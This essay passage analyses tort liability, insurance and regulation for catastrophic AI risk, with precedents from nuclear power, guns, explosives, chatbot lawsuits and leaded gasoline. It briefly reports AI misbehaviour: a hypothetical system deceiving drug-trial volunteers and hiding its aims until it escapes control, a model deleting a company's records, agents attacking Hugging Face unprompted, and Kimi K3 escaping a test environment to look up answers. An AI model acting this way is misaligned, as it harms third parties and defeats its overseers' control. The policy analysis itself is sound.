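In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that has less than $1 trillion in assets and can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1% risk of disaster, but the disaster would do $5 trillion of damage with the more profitable release, compared with $1 trillion with the other. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release.

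In another of his examples, a developer owns $5 billion and could cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion. It can choose among three safety programs:

| Program | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected damage | Company's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

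The comprehensive program is best for society because its cost and expected damage total $400 million, compared with about $2 billion for the basic program. But under strict liability the company would choose the basic program, because its own expected cost is $60 million with that program and $205 million with the comprehensive one.

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law handles this better. A developer that paid for the comprehensive program might persuade a jury that it had taken reasonable care, and would then owe nothing. This gives even a judgment-proof company an incentive to spend more on safety, although jurors' hindsight bias weakens that incentive.

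A company's value can also disappear before its victims collect. Investors once valued Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, at more than $1 billion. Families sued over the deaths of users who were minors, and in October 2026 the company announced its bankruptcy. In early December a buyer won its platform at auction for about $32 million, subject to court approval. The lawsuits may not be why the company failed, and the harm they describe is far smaller than a global catastrophe. But if a family won $50 million from Character.AI now, the winning bid for the company's main asset would not cover the award, and other creditors would want a share of the money.

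Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimated that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of insurance. He thought a bill of that size could bankrupt many AI startups but not Google or Meta. Some of his figures are already out of date. He valued Anthropic at about $60 billion, but its market value was roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026. Even $1.75 trillion would not cover a very large disaster. At the Department of Transportation's value of $9.2 million per death, a million deaths come to $9.2 trillion, and Anthropic's shares would be worth far less by the time anyone tried to collect.

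Ramakrishnan also worries about what a developer might do between a disaster and the verdict. A developer that expects ruinous damages has little left to lose, so it might rush ahead with a riskier model in the hope of earning enough to survive. He calls this a "gamble for resurrection".

### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He therefore wants developers to pay for those risks before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked.

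Weil imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and can't find enough volunteers. Instead of telling its supervisors, it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects and sue. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries. But the developer also released a system willing to deceive people, and punitive damages would cover the danger that a more cunning one would have behaved well until it could escape human control.

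Suppose a catastrophe would do damage L, and k near misses happen for every catastrophe. To make developers bear the full cost, courts would have to charge L/k for each near miss, which works only if a developer and its insurers can pay that much. If they can pay at most $20 billion per near miss, Trout's figure, the payments would cover damage of up to $20 trillion with 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, but only $200 billion with ten. Weil concedes that if near misses are that rare, punitive damages probably won't deter the most extreme risks, and regulators may have to approve models before release.

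The scheme could not cover the full cost of extinction. At $9.2 million per life, eight billion deaths come to about $74,000 trillion, and 1,000 payments of $20 billion would cover less than 1/3,000 of that. But a developer that had to pay $20 billion for a near miss would still take much more care than one that paid only for the volunteers' injuries.

Trout (2024) objects in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that no court has used punitive damages this way, and that doing so may violate the constitutional right to due process. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the ordinary damages, so a near miss that did $1 million of harm could rarely lead to $10 million in punitive damages, let alone $20 billion. Trout also expects courts to estimate the risks inconsistently, and thinks developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety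 research.

The estimates would be difficult. If a court applied Weil's proposal to the incident in which Claude Opus 4.7 deleted a real company's records during a hacking exercise, it would have to decide how much risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe the incident revealed. An expert who agreed with LeCun would say none, and one who agreed with Bengio might say a great deal, so the award could range from zero to billions of dollars.

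In a comment on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil also acknowledges that developers would have a strong reason to prevent the small harms that lead to lawsuits, and might do so without making a catastrophe much less likely. He would therefore base the damages mainly on how far preventing the smaller harm also reduces the larger risk. This is sensible in principle, but courts would have to estimate that reduction as well.

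### Nuclear power and pooled insurance

Electricity companies faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when most of them would not build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, according to Trout's 2025 article. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which required plants to carry insurance, directed claims to their operators, capped the operators' liability and promised government money for losses beyond the insurance. No insurer wanted to cover a meltdown alone, so insurers formed a pool.

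Congress later replaced most of the government's share with payments from the industry. If an accident costs more than the damaged plant's own insurance covers, every reactor owner in the country has to contribute. The insurance and these contributions together now provide roughly $16 billion.

Trout offers some evidence that insurers can judge the risk of rare disasters. A 1981 study calculated from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operating one reactor, whereas a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. But insurers earn more by charging for a higher risk, so their estimate may have been more accurate partly because they had a reason to be pessimistic.

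The government priced the risk much more crudely. It set each plant's fee by multiplying the plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, as Trout explained in his earlier paper. An operator could not lower its fee by running the plant more carefully.

The cap is harder to defend. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that it limits what companies owe but not the harm an accident can do. Japan's government has estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster, including cleanup and decommissioning, at roughly ten times the American pool. Weil thinks a cap makes sense only if liability is meant to compensate victims rather than prevent accidents, and he rejects one for AI.

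Pooling works for nuclear power because the other owners can still pay after a meltdown at one plant. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists a bounded maximum loss as one condition for insuring a risk, and an unrecoverable catastrophe has no useful bound. Even ordinary AI failures may be harder to pool than reactor accidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a single defect could produce claims from a large part of the economy at once.

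### What recent papers recommend

Researchers who have studied the nuclear scheme mostly want to adapt it rather than copy it. In 2024, Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* called it a successful precedent but not a complete substitute for regulation. His 2025 article recommends requiring the few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance against specific catastrophes. Insurers told him they might cover a few hundred million dollars at a steep price, but he doubts the market would supply much more than $500 million. He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. His proposal would not let a developer use an insurer it owned by itself, because that insurer would have little reason to challenge its parent company.

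Trout expected the judgment-proof problem to be the industry's main distortion, but concluded that competition and overconfidence matter at least as much. He thinks Altman and Musk would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* also favors a mutual insurer for the most extreme risks, along with government backstops and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster happens. It warns that a catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers suddenly withdrew. Trout works for an AI insurance company, so he has a commercial interest in these proposals, though the report's other contributors include academics and people from established insurers.

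Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, is more doubtful about government backstops. Governments help insure vaccines and nuclear power partly because the public benefits from them. Tran questions whether taxpayers should do the same for private AI companies whose products may not provide a comparable public good. A national scheme would also struggle to compensate victims abroad.

Trout acknowledged in 2024 that even a government could not compensate people for extinction. He proposed charging developers a fee for each training run, based on expert estimates of its risk, and spending some of the money on safety research. The fee would work more like a tax on risk than insurance, and developers would pay it before a catastrophe, while people could still be protected.

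Ramakrishnan concludes that liability is inadequate by itself and sometimes counterproductive, because developers, like carmakers before them, may avoid investigating dangers if juries could hold the results against them. He wants the law to require these investigations and to give independent experts or officials the power to check them before anyone is hurt. Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) argues that lawsuits should play the main role, while Ramakrishnan and others think they should mostly fill gaps until regulators take over. For unrecoverable risks, Ramakrishnan has the better argument, because a regulator can act without waiting for a warning that may never come.

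### Taking the same risk again and again

An insurer can make up one year's losses in the next, but extinction is permanent, so a risk that seems small for one release adds up to a much larger one when companies keep taking it.

Suppose every release carries the same risk p of extinction, and surviving one release does not change the risk of the next. The chance of surviving n releases is then (1 − p)ⁿ.

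| Risk per release | Survival after 10 | Survival after 35 | Survival after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 1% | 90% | 70% | 37% |
| 2% | 82% | 49% | 13% |

If each release carries a 2% risk of human extinction, the chance of survival falls below one half with the 35th release. Häggström therefore warned that humanity would more likely be extinct than alive after a few dozen releases at that level. Several companies each release several models a year, so 35 releases might take only two or three years. For any small risk p per release, the chance of survival falls to one half after about 0.69/p releases.

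The calculation shows what would happen if each developer accepted a 2% risk for each model. Nobody has shown that a release today carries a 2% risk. Keeping the total risk of 35 releases to 2% would require limiting the risk of each to about 0.06%.

The releases are probably not independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the industry's safety methods work and no release is dangerous, and a 50% chance that they don't and each release carries a 4% risk. The average risk per release is still 2%, but the chance of surviving 35 releases is now 62%, compared with 49% if the releases were independent. Each safe release is also mild evidence that the methods work. In the extreme case, where one hidden fact decides the outcome of every release, all 35 releases together are no riskier than the first alone.

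The risk per release can also change over time. If it starts at 2% and falls by a tenth with each release, the chance of survival stays above about 82% however many releases follow. If it rises as models become more capable, the cumulative risk grows faster than the table suggests. The formula therefore doesn't show that repeated releases must end in disaster, but developers can't assume that safety will improve fast enough.

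### Could a nuclear test ignite the atmosphere?

Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, Manhattan Project physicists worried that the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the air and end life on Earth. Häggström recounts that most of them thought this very unlikely, and that three looked into it more closely. The three agreed, but ended their report by writing that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experiments "makes further work on the subject highly desirable". The report is dated 1946, so this is better evidence that doubts lingered than that the project's leaders ignored a written warning.

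The novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, had told her he would have stopped if the risk of igniting the atmosphere had been above about three in a million. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had done early calculations, later denied that ignition had ever been a real possibility. If Buck's account is right, the 2% risk that Aaronson was willing to accept from AI is nearly 7,000 times Compton's limit.

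We now know the test could not have ignited the atmosphere, but we should judge the physicists on what they knew in 1945. They had fairly good reason for confidence, because they could calculate that the burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it. Nobody can make a comparable calculation about what a new AI model will do. The laws of physics are also the same for every bomb, so once the first test had gone safely, another of the same size added practically no risk of igniting the atmosphere, but a new AI model can differ from its predecessors in ways its developer doesn't understand.

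Häggström sees a similarity between the physicists' report and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which concluded that the model was probably not yet capable of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, but added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 anyway. The resemblance is real, but researchers commonly ask for more research. Whether going ahead was justified depends on whether the remaining doubt was small enough.

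### Recoverable disasters and the cost of caution

Society could recover from many AI disasters. Engineers could restore a power grid after a cyberattack, and a country could rebuild after a terrible pandemic, though it could not bring back the dead. Courts could order compensation, and legislators could learn from what happened. Defenders of AI developers can fairly object when critics treat every serious accident as a step toward extinction. For most dangers, insurance and lawsuits can serve many of the same purposes they did in the precedents, at least until the damages exceed the company's assets.

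Preparing for recoverable disasters may also make unrecoverable ones less likely. Trout expects this wherever the two have similar causes. For example, better monitoring might stop both an agent about to break into one company and an agent trying to copy itself across the internet.

Extreme caution can also do irreversible harm. Weil says that American rules and liability law almost entirely stifled nuclear energy, although it proved much safer than coal or gas. If he is right, some people died of air pollution from power plants that reactors could have replaced. A permanent ban on AI could similarly deprive every later generation of its benefits.

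A society that delays a release can usually reverse that decision the next year, but it could not reverse a loss of control over its future. This is a much stronger reason for a limited delay than for a permanent ban.

### Does this excuse developers or demand more of them?

A developer isn't excused by the fact that no court will ever convict it of causing human extinction. If it were, a company could escape blame by making its possible harm large enough. The same reasoning applies to smaller risks. A driver with no insurance and no savings has at least as much reason to drive carefully as a rich one, because the victims of a crash would get nothing.

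People tolerate many hazardous businesses partly because a company that hurts someone can usually compensate them, withdraw its product and do better. A developer that risks an unrecoverable catastrophe can't do any of this afterwards, so it owes the public more beforehand. It should have to show outsiders that the risk is very low before it trains or releases a dangerous model, and it should report its near misses even when nobody could sue over them. It should also assess the combined risk of a whole series of models, not only the next one.

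Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators consider making officers and directors personally liable if they failed to hire independent investigators before a catastrophe. An executive could never compensate for a million deaths, but the risk of losing a fortune might still persuade him to hire the investigators.

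## Danger from what a product can do, not from a defect

Part of the danger from AI is a capability hazard, which comes from a product doing well what it was made to do. A rifle that kills a man at 200 yards has worked as designed. Similarly, if a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the model is applying software skills that its developer worked hard to give it. The Ford Pinto and Cutter's polio vaccine, by contrast, hurt people because they were defective. The Pinto's fuel tank should have held its gasoline in a crash, and the vaccine should have contained only dead virus.

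A defender of AI developers can therefore argue that verdicts about leaking fuel tanks don't apply to them. But for centuries companies have sold products that are dangerous even when they work properly, and society doesn't simply excuse them. Guns and explosives are the closest precedents, and American law treats the two quite differently.

### Why an accurate gun has no defect

American courts recognize three kinds of product defect. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, the 1998 successor to the work that contains comment k, defines them roughly like this:

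- A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, however careful the company was. The snail in the ginger beer is an example.
- It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product isn't reasonably safe without it. Every Pinto that lacked the one-dollar baffle had the same weakness.
- It has a warning defect if it isn't reasonably safe because the company left out a reasonable instruction or warning, such as a serious side effect on a drug's leaflet.

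A gun that fires accurately has no manufacturing, design or warning defect. It matches its blueprint. Nobody can design a gun that will shoot a burglar but not a shopkeeper, and buyers don't need a label explaining that bullets kill because they already know it.

Guns can still be defective in other ways. For decades, owners of Remington's Model 700 rifle complained that it sometimes fired without anyone touching the trigger. Remington denied that the rifle was defective but agreed, in a class-action settlement, to replace the triggers on request. An alternative design can also prevent some accidents, for example by showing that a round is still in the chamber. The argument that a gun has no defect is therefore strongest when someone deliberately aims and fires it.

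One court did hold gun makers liable for deliberate shootings. A robber shot Olen Kelley, a Maryland grocery clerk, with a "Saturday night special", a cheap, short-barreled handgun. In 1985 Maryland's highest court agreed that the gun had no defect, but allowed victims to sue the makers of such guns because the guns were too inaccurate and unreliable to be much use except in crime. The state's legislature overturned the rule three years later. The court's reasoning would not apply to most AI models, which have many legitimate uses, but it might apply to a model trained only to write malicious software.

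### When a gun maker must answer for a shooting

Cities and crime victims sued many gun makers in the 1990s and early 2000s. Congress responded in 2005 with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act. According to the text in the U.S. Code, one purpose was to block lawsuits over crimes committed with a gun "when the product functioned as designed and intended". The act has six exceptions:

- Victims can sue someone convicted of supplying a gun knowing that the recipient would use it in a violent or drug crime.
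- They can sue a seller who gave a gun to a person likely to misuse it, or who was negligent because he broke a safety law.
- They can sue a maker or seller that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns, if this led to the harm.
- Buyers can sue over a broken contract or warranty.
- People can sue over injuries from a defect in a gun's design or manufacture.
- The Attorney General can enforce federal gun laws.

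The exception for defects does not cover design claims when firing the gun was a crime. Everytown Law's *VII. Product Defect Exception* explains that the law treats the crime as the only cause of the injury. In 2001, a 13-year-old boy in Illinois killed his friend with his father's pistol, which he thought he had unloaded by removing the magazine. The friend's family argued that the manufacturer could have added a part that stops the gun from firing without its magazine. The Illinois Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2009 because the boy's recklessness was a crime. A similar rule for cars would have let Ford escape a lawsuit over the Pinto's fuel tank whenever the driver who hit the car was drunk.

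The exception for illegal marketing led to the best-known payment. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut with a rifle that his mother had bought legally. Nine families sued Remington, which sold the rifle under its Bushmaster brand. The company had promoted it to young men with slogans such as "Consider your man card reissued", and the families argued that this broke a state law against unfair business practices. The Connecticut Supreme Court allowed that claim to proceed by 4 votes to 3 in 2019. Remington went bankrupt, and its insurers agreed to pay $73 million in February 2022, so no jury decided whether the advertisements had influenced the gunman.

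Mexico tried to use the same exception against seven American gun makers. The country has only one gun store, and its government says up to 90% of the guns recovered at its crime scenes came from the United States. Mexico alleged that the companies supplied dealers they knew were selling to traffickers, did too little to police those dealers, and designed guns to appeal to drug cartels. One Colt pistol, for example, carries a picture of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata.

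The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the lawsuit in June 2025. Kagan (2025) explained in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* that a company aids a crime only if it does something to help and wants the crime to succeed. An ordinary merchant doesn't become an accomplice just by knowing that some customers will misuse her goods. Mexico had not named the bad dealers, and the manufacturers didn't sell to dealers directly. At most, Mexico had plausibly alleged that the companies were indifferent.

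Kagan contrasted them with a mail-order pharmacy that an earlier court had found guilty. The pharmacy sold a small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month. A typical doctor bought 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, so this doctor was buying at least 300 times as much morphine. The pharmacy also offered him special discounts, pressed him to buy more, and carried on after law enforcement warned it.

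This standard makes sense for deciding who is an accomplice to a crime, but it is a low standard for a company's conduct, because a company can behave badly without being a criminal. The court accepted that responsible gun makers might well restrict how their dealers sell, and denied only that failing to do so made them criminals.

### Explosives: paying without fault, and permits

The law on explosives is stricter. It grew partly out of an English case, *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868). In 1860 a new reservoir in Lancashire burst into disused mine shafts and flooded a neighbor's coal mine. The owner, John Rylands, had hired contractors to build the reservoir and had not known about the shafts, but the House of Lords still made him pay. Colin Blackburn, a judge in the court below, had written that anyone who keeps something on his land that is likely to cause harm if it escapes must "keep it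 in at his peril".

American courts apply a similar rule to blasting. Under section 519 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, anyone who carries on an "abnormally dangerous activity" must pay for the harm it causes, even if they took the utmost care. The rule covers only the kind of harm whose risk makes the activity abnormally dangerous. In a 1954 case in Washington State, the noise of blasting frightened mink on a farm into killing their young, and the court did not make the blasting company pay.

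Section 520 lists six factors for deciding whether an activity qualifies. Courts weigh them together, so an activity need not satisfy all six.

| Factor | Blasting in a city | Running a frontier model as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Yes | Disputed |
| Harm likely to be great | Yes | Possibly very great |
| Reasonable care can't remove the risk | Yes | Yes, with present methods |
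| Uncommon activity | Yes | Training is rare, but using AI is common |
| Unsuitable place | Yes | Hard to apply to software |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Sometimes | Disputed |

Gabriel Weil, who proposed punitive damages for near misses, also wants courts to treat training and deploying frontier models as abnormally dangerous. Judging by the table, his case seems reasonable but not easy. Two of the disputed entries depend on the disagreement about risk between LeCun and Bengio.

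Strict liability for dynamite usually falls on the company that sets it off, and seldom on its manufacturer. In a 1990 case about a chemical spill from a railroad car, Judge Richard Posner wrote that abnormal danger is "a property not of substances, but of activities". He refused to hold the chemical's manufacturer strictly liable for shipping it.

Manufacturers have also escaped liability for bombings. In 1995 Timothy McVeigh used ammonium nitrate, a common fertilizer, in the bomb that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City. Victims sued a company that they said had made the fertilizer, arguing that an additive would have stopped it from exploding. In 1998 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit. It ruled that the bombers' crime had caused the deaths and that the fertilizer was not defective, even if it could have been made safer, because it was no more dangerous than an ordinary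 buyer, such as a farmer, would expect.

Governments rely more on controlling who can get explosives. Since 2003, anyone in the United States who buys commercial explosives such as dynamite has needed a federal license or permit. The government checks the buyer's background and sets rules for storage. Federal law requires no such permit to buy an ordinary rifle, although licensed dealers must run a background check. The European Union bars the general public, but not farmers, from buying fertilizer with a high concentration of ammonium nitrate.

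Gun law mostly holds the user responsible, unless the company did something else wrong. Blasting law makes the company pay for harm even if it did nothing else wrong, because it chose to run a dangerous business and profits from it. Permit rules are meant to prevent the harm, and they also require sellers to check who is buying. These approaches are compatible. A terrorist deserves the blame for a bombing, and a seller who gave him dynamite without asking for a permit would deserve some too.

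### Hacking skill in AI models

AI models raise the same problem most clearly in computer security. Someone has to find a flaw in a program before fixing it, and often has to show that an attacker could use it. A model that can do this work for a software company can also do it for a criminal.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its hardest test yet, a simulated company network with good security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the newest model's median cost was $168 and that the institute's chief executive had expected the network "to hold for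 a lot longer".

The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A public version of the model would have a harder time attacking a real company with alert defenders. The test still shows what the models can do once somebody removes or gets around the safeguards.

Constantin adds that the institute thinks its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. A model gets this rating because of its capabilities, not because of a defect like those exposed by Ford's crash tests.

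The gun makers' excuse that the user is to blame fits AI developers poorly when they run a model on their own computers. A criminal who attacks a hospital is guilty whatever tool he used, but the developer may share the blame if it knowingly keeps serving him. A gun maker sells to a distributor, which sells to a dealer, and never sees the gun again, whereas a developer receives every request its customers send and can close an account in seconds. If it noticed that a customer was attacking hospitals and did not cut him off, its conduct would be closer to that of the pharmacy that went on selling morphine than to that of Smith & Wesson.

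Strict liability fits best when the developer runs the agents itself. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI was like a blasting company whose rocks had landed on a neighbor's roof, so it should pay for the damage. When a customer uses a model to commit a crime, the customer sets off the dynamite, so the comparison less clearly supports making the developer pay.

Controlling access is the most promising way to address hacking. A developer could keep the strongest abilities for security teams whose identity it has checked, much as the government gives explosives permits to quarries. One drawback is that a small charity with old software might not qualify. Governments are considering controls too. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which cites Reuters, China proposed in October 2026 to ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious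 software and to restrict exports of tools that find flaws automatically.

Access controls fail once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone can then copy and run the model. This is worse than losing track of dynamite, because a thief can use each stick only once but can run a copied model thousands of times and share it with others. A company that publishes weights can hardly defend itself by claiming to control who uses them. It would have to show that the model is safe no matter who uses it, perhaps by removing the dangerous ability first.

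### Can a developer remove the dangerous ability?

If a developer could cheaply remove a model's hacking skill without affecting its other abilities, failing to do so would be a design defect, like omitting the baffle from the Pinto. If it can't, the developer has to decide whether to build the model at all and whom to give it to.

The Chinese developer Moonshot tested this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to publish (summarized in Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot found that the model had become steadily better at hacking during training, and traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the model's practice exercises. It removed both but kept ordinary programming tasks. It then tested how often the model could write a working attack on a recently disclosed flaw in real software, with three attempts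 per flaw.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro with the security material | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the figures for K3 and for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model that solved 85.7%. Removing the material doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five sixths of the improvement over its predecessor.

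Even this reduction matters less to a criminal who can choose his target. If the model's chances against different programs were independent, an attacker with two target programs would break at least one 96% of the time with the released model and 99% of the time with the version that had seen the material. These figures are based on Moonshot's test, which gave the model the source code and a hint, so real attacks would often be harder.

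Hacking skill probably survived because it overlaps heavily with programming. Someone who understands exactly how a program works can often see how to break it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees such skill increasingly emerging from general improvements in programming and autonomy rather than from deliberate training. K3.1 Pro stayed close to the best closed models at programming, scoring 65.7% on one test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5.

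Other dangerous abilities may be easier to separate from useful ones. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of fairly small models. The models learned much less about the subject, showed no loss of unrelated abilities, and resisted a good deal of later training meant to teach it. They could still use such information when someone supplied it in a prompt. Facts about particular pathogens are easier to leave out than a general skill, because a model can learn to write good software without reading them. But a much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts.

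Moonshot reduced one dangerous ability and still had a competitive product, so developers can't claim that such abilities are impossible to reduce. Anyone who releases an open model without trying needs to explain why. But critics can't say that a simple fix would have made Moonshot's model safe, as they could of the Pinto's fuel tank. At 81%, the remaining danger is large enough that Moonshot still has to justify publishing the weights.

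The company's justification, as Maier reports it, is that it did not want open weights to extend the limits of what AI can do in hacking, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The company also argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old software that security experts rarely look at. This is a serious argument, but the comparison with closed models is weaker than it sounds. A closed model comes with safeguards and a developer who can cut off a criminal, so the same skill is more dangerous in a model without them.

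### A model that pursues the wrong goal

The comparison with guns works only when a person directs the AI to do harm. Constantin reports that Moonshot's earlier model, K3, escaped from a test environment to look up the answers online. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although nobody had told them to. These cases look more like the Remington rifle that owners said could fire by itself, so it is natural to call misalignment a defect.

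Lawyers could argue about whether a model that breaks its developer's published rules has a manufacturing defect or a design defect. If the intended design is a model that follows those rules, breaking them is a departure from the design, which sounds like a manufacturing defect. But a manufacturing defect usually affects a few units, whereas every copy of a model has the same flaw. That suggests a design defect, with the training methods as part of the design.

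The choice matters because someone alleging a design defect normally has to describe a reasonable alternative. If nobody knows how to train a reliably aligned model, a developer could say that no alternative existed. This defense would best protect the most dangerous products, since a company would escape liability whenever nobody understood its product well enough to design a safer one. Comment k avoids that result for medicines by also requiring that the known risk be reasonable. The Restatement (Third) similarly suggests that courts might call a design defective even without a reasonable alternative if the product is very dangerous and has little value, such as a toy gun that fires hard pellets at children.

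A frontier model is too useful for the toy gun exception. But the alternative design could be the same model with fewer permissions, better monitoring or a requirement to ask a person before doing anything irreversible. Engineers already know how to build all of these, so a developer that left them out could have designed a safer product even if alignment remained unsolved.

Capability also makes any such defect more dangerous. Suppose a flaw leads a model to ignore its instructions once in every 10,000 tasks. This would be a nuisance in a model that only sorts email, but it could be a disaster in one that can break into a well-defended network for $168. A developer that improves its model's hacking skill therefore has to make the model more reliable to keep the danger at the same level. For loss of control, the difference between a capable product and a defective one doesn't excuse developers,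 and it strengthens the case for demanding more care.

### Chatbots in court

Courts have begun to treat AI systems as products that can have defective designs, in cases about chatbots and vulnerable users. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become deeply attached to one of its characters, died by suicide. The company argued that the characters' words were speech protected by the US Constitution. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the lawsuit to continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

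In November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting minors hold open-ended conversations with its characters, which suggests that a safer design had been available all along. The company agreed to settle the case in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the old design was defective or had caused Sewell's death.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, made a similar claim against OpenAI. They alleged that the company had designed ChatGPT to encourage emotional dependence, and that its systems had flagged hundreds of Adam's messages about self-harm but never ended a conversation. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had misused it by breaking its terms of use. Gun makers likewise argue that responsibility lies with the user. That argument is much less convincing for a distressed teenager than for an armed robber,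 because a company that expects teenagers to use its product has to expect that some of them will be in distress.

By June 2026 more than 20 lawsuits were pending against OpenAI alone, as Stan reported, and courts had refused to apply Section 230, a law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. That month Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The state alleges that ChatGPT is a dangerous product that contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide, and it seeks to hold Altman personally liable. The two accusations differ because a determined killer who plans a shooting with a chatbot's help is mainly misusing it, while a chatbot that draws a lonely person toward suicide is dangerous because of its own behavior.

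The chatbot cases also show that a company can't always defend a product by saying it worked as intended. A companion character that keeps a teenager talking for hours may be doing what its designers wanted, but a court can still call the design defective if a reasonable alternative, such as an age check, would have prevented harm. Gun makers get most of their protection from a special act of Congress, and AI developers have no equivalent.

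Lawsuits over defects help least when the danger comes from a product that works. Parents suing over a chatbot can point to a missing age check. A hospital attacked by someone using a model that worked perfectly would have to show some other fault, such as that the developer had seen the attack coming and left the attacker's account open. David Sacks, the White House adviser who opposed an "FDA for AI", nonetheless thinks that ordinary lawsuits are enough. Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* quotes his advice to AI companies in September 2026: "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability."

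## Risks borne by people who never bought the product

A criminal who uses an AI model to shut down a hospital can endanger patients who have never used one. These patients are third-party risk bearers, people exposed to a product's danger who neither bought nor used it. A teenager who confides in a chatbot, by contrast, is using the developer's product.

Customers who dislike a product's risks can buy something else, and losing enough of them gives the company a reason to make the product safer. People who never bought the product can't stop buying it, so a company can endanger them without losing sales.

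Cigarettes and cars mainly endanger the people who use them. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention attributes about 480,000 American deaths a year to smoking, and only about 41,000 of those, or 9%, to secondhand smoke. Cars endanger bystanders somewhat more. About 18% of people killed on American roads in 2023 were pedestrians, but most of the others were traveling in a vehicle. Users don't always choose these risks freely, since many smokers became addicted as teenagers, and Richard Grimshaw was a thirteen-year-old passenger in somebody else's Pinto.

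An AI catastrophe would harm people whether or not they had ever used AI. In *Ethical risk for AI*, Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) distinguish between deciding about a risk, benefiting from it and being exposed to it. An adult who smokes knowing the facts does all three, and so do the managers of an AI company. But most people on Earth are exposed to the risk from AI without deciding anything, and can only hope to benefit. Douglas and colleagues think such people are in danger of domination, meaning subjection to someone else's decisions without a say in them.

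Leaded gasoline and the chemicals known as PFAS are the corporate precedents that come closest to this situation.

### How lead got into gasoline

In December 1921, researchers at General Motors discovered that tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, prevented "knock", the badly timed combustion that wastes an engine's power. A penny's worth treated a gallon. People had known since Roman times that lead was poisonous. Kovarik (2005) reports in *ETHYL* that scientists at MIT, Harvard and Yale warned the company about its plans. The US Public Health Service asked whether leaded gasoline might be a serious menace to public health. Thomas Midgley, who managed the research, replied that the company had considered the problem seriously but had no experimental data. The fuel went on sale in February 1923.

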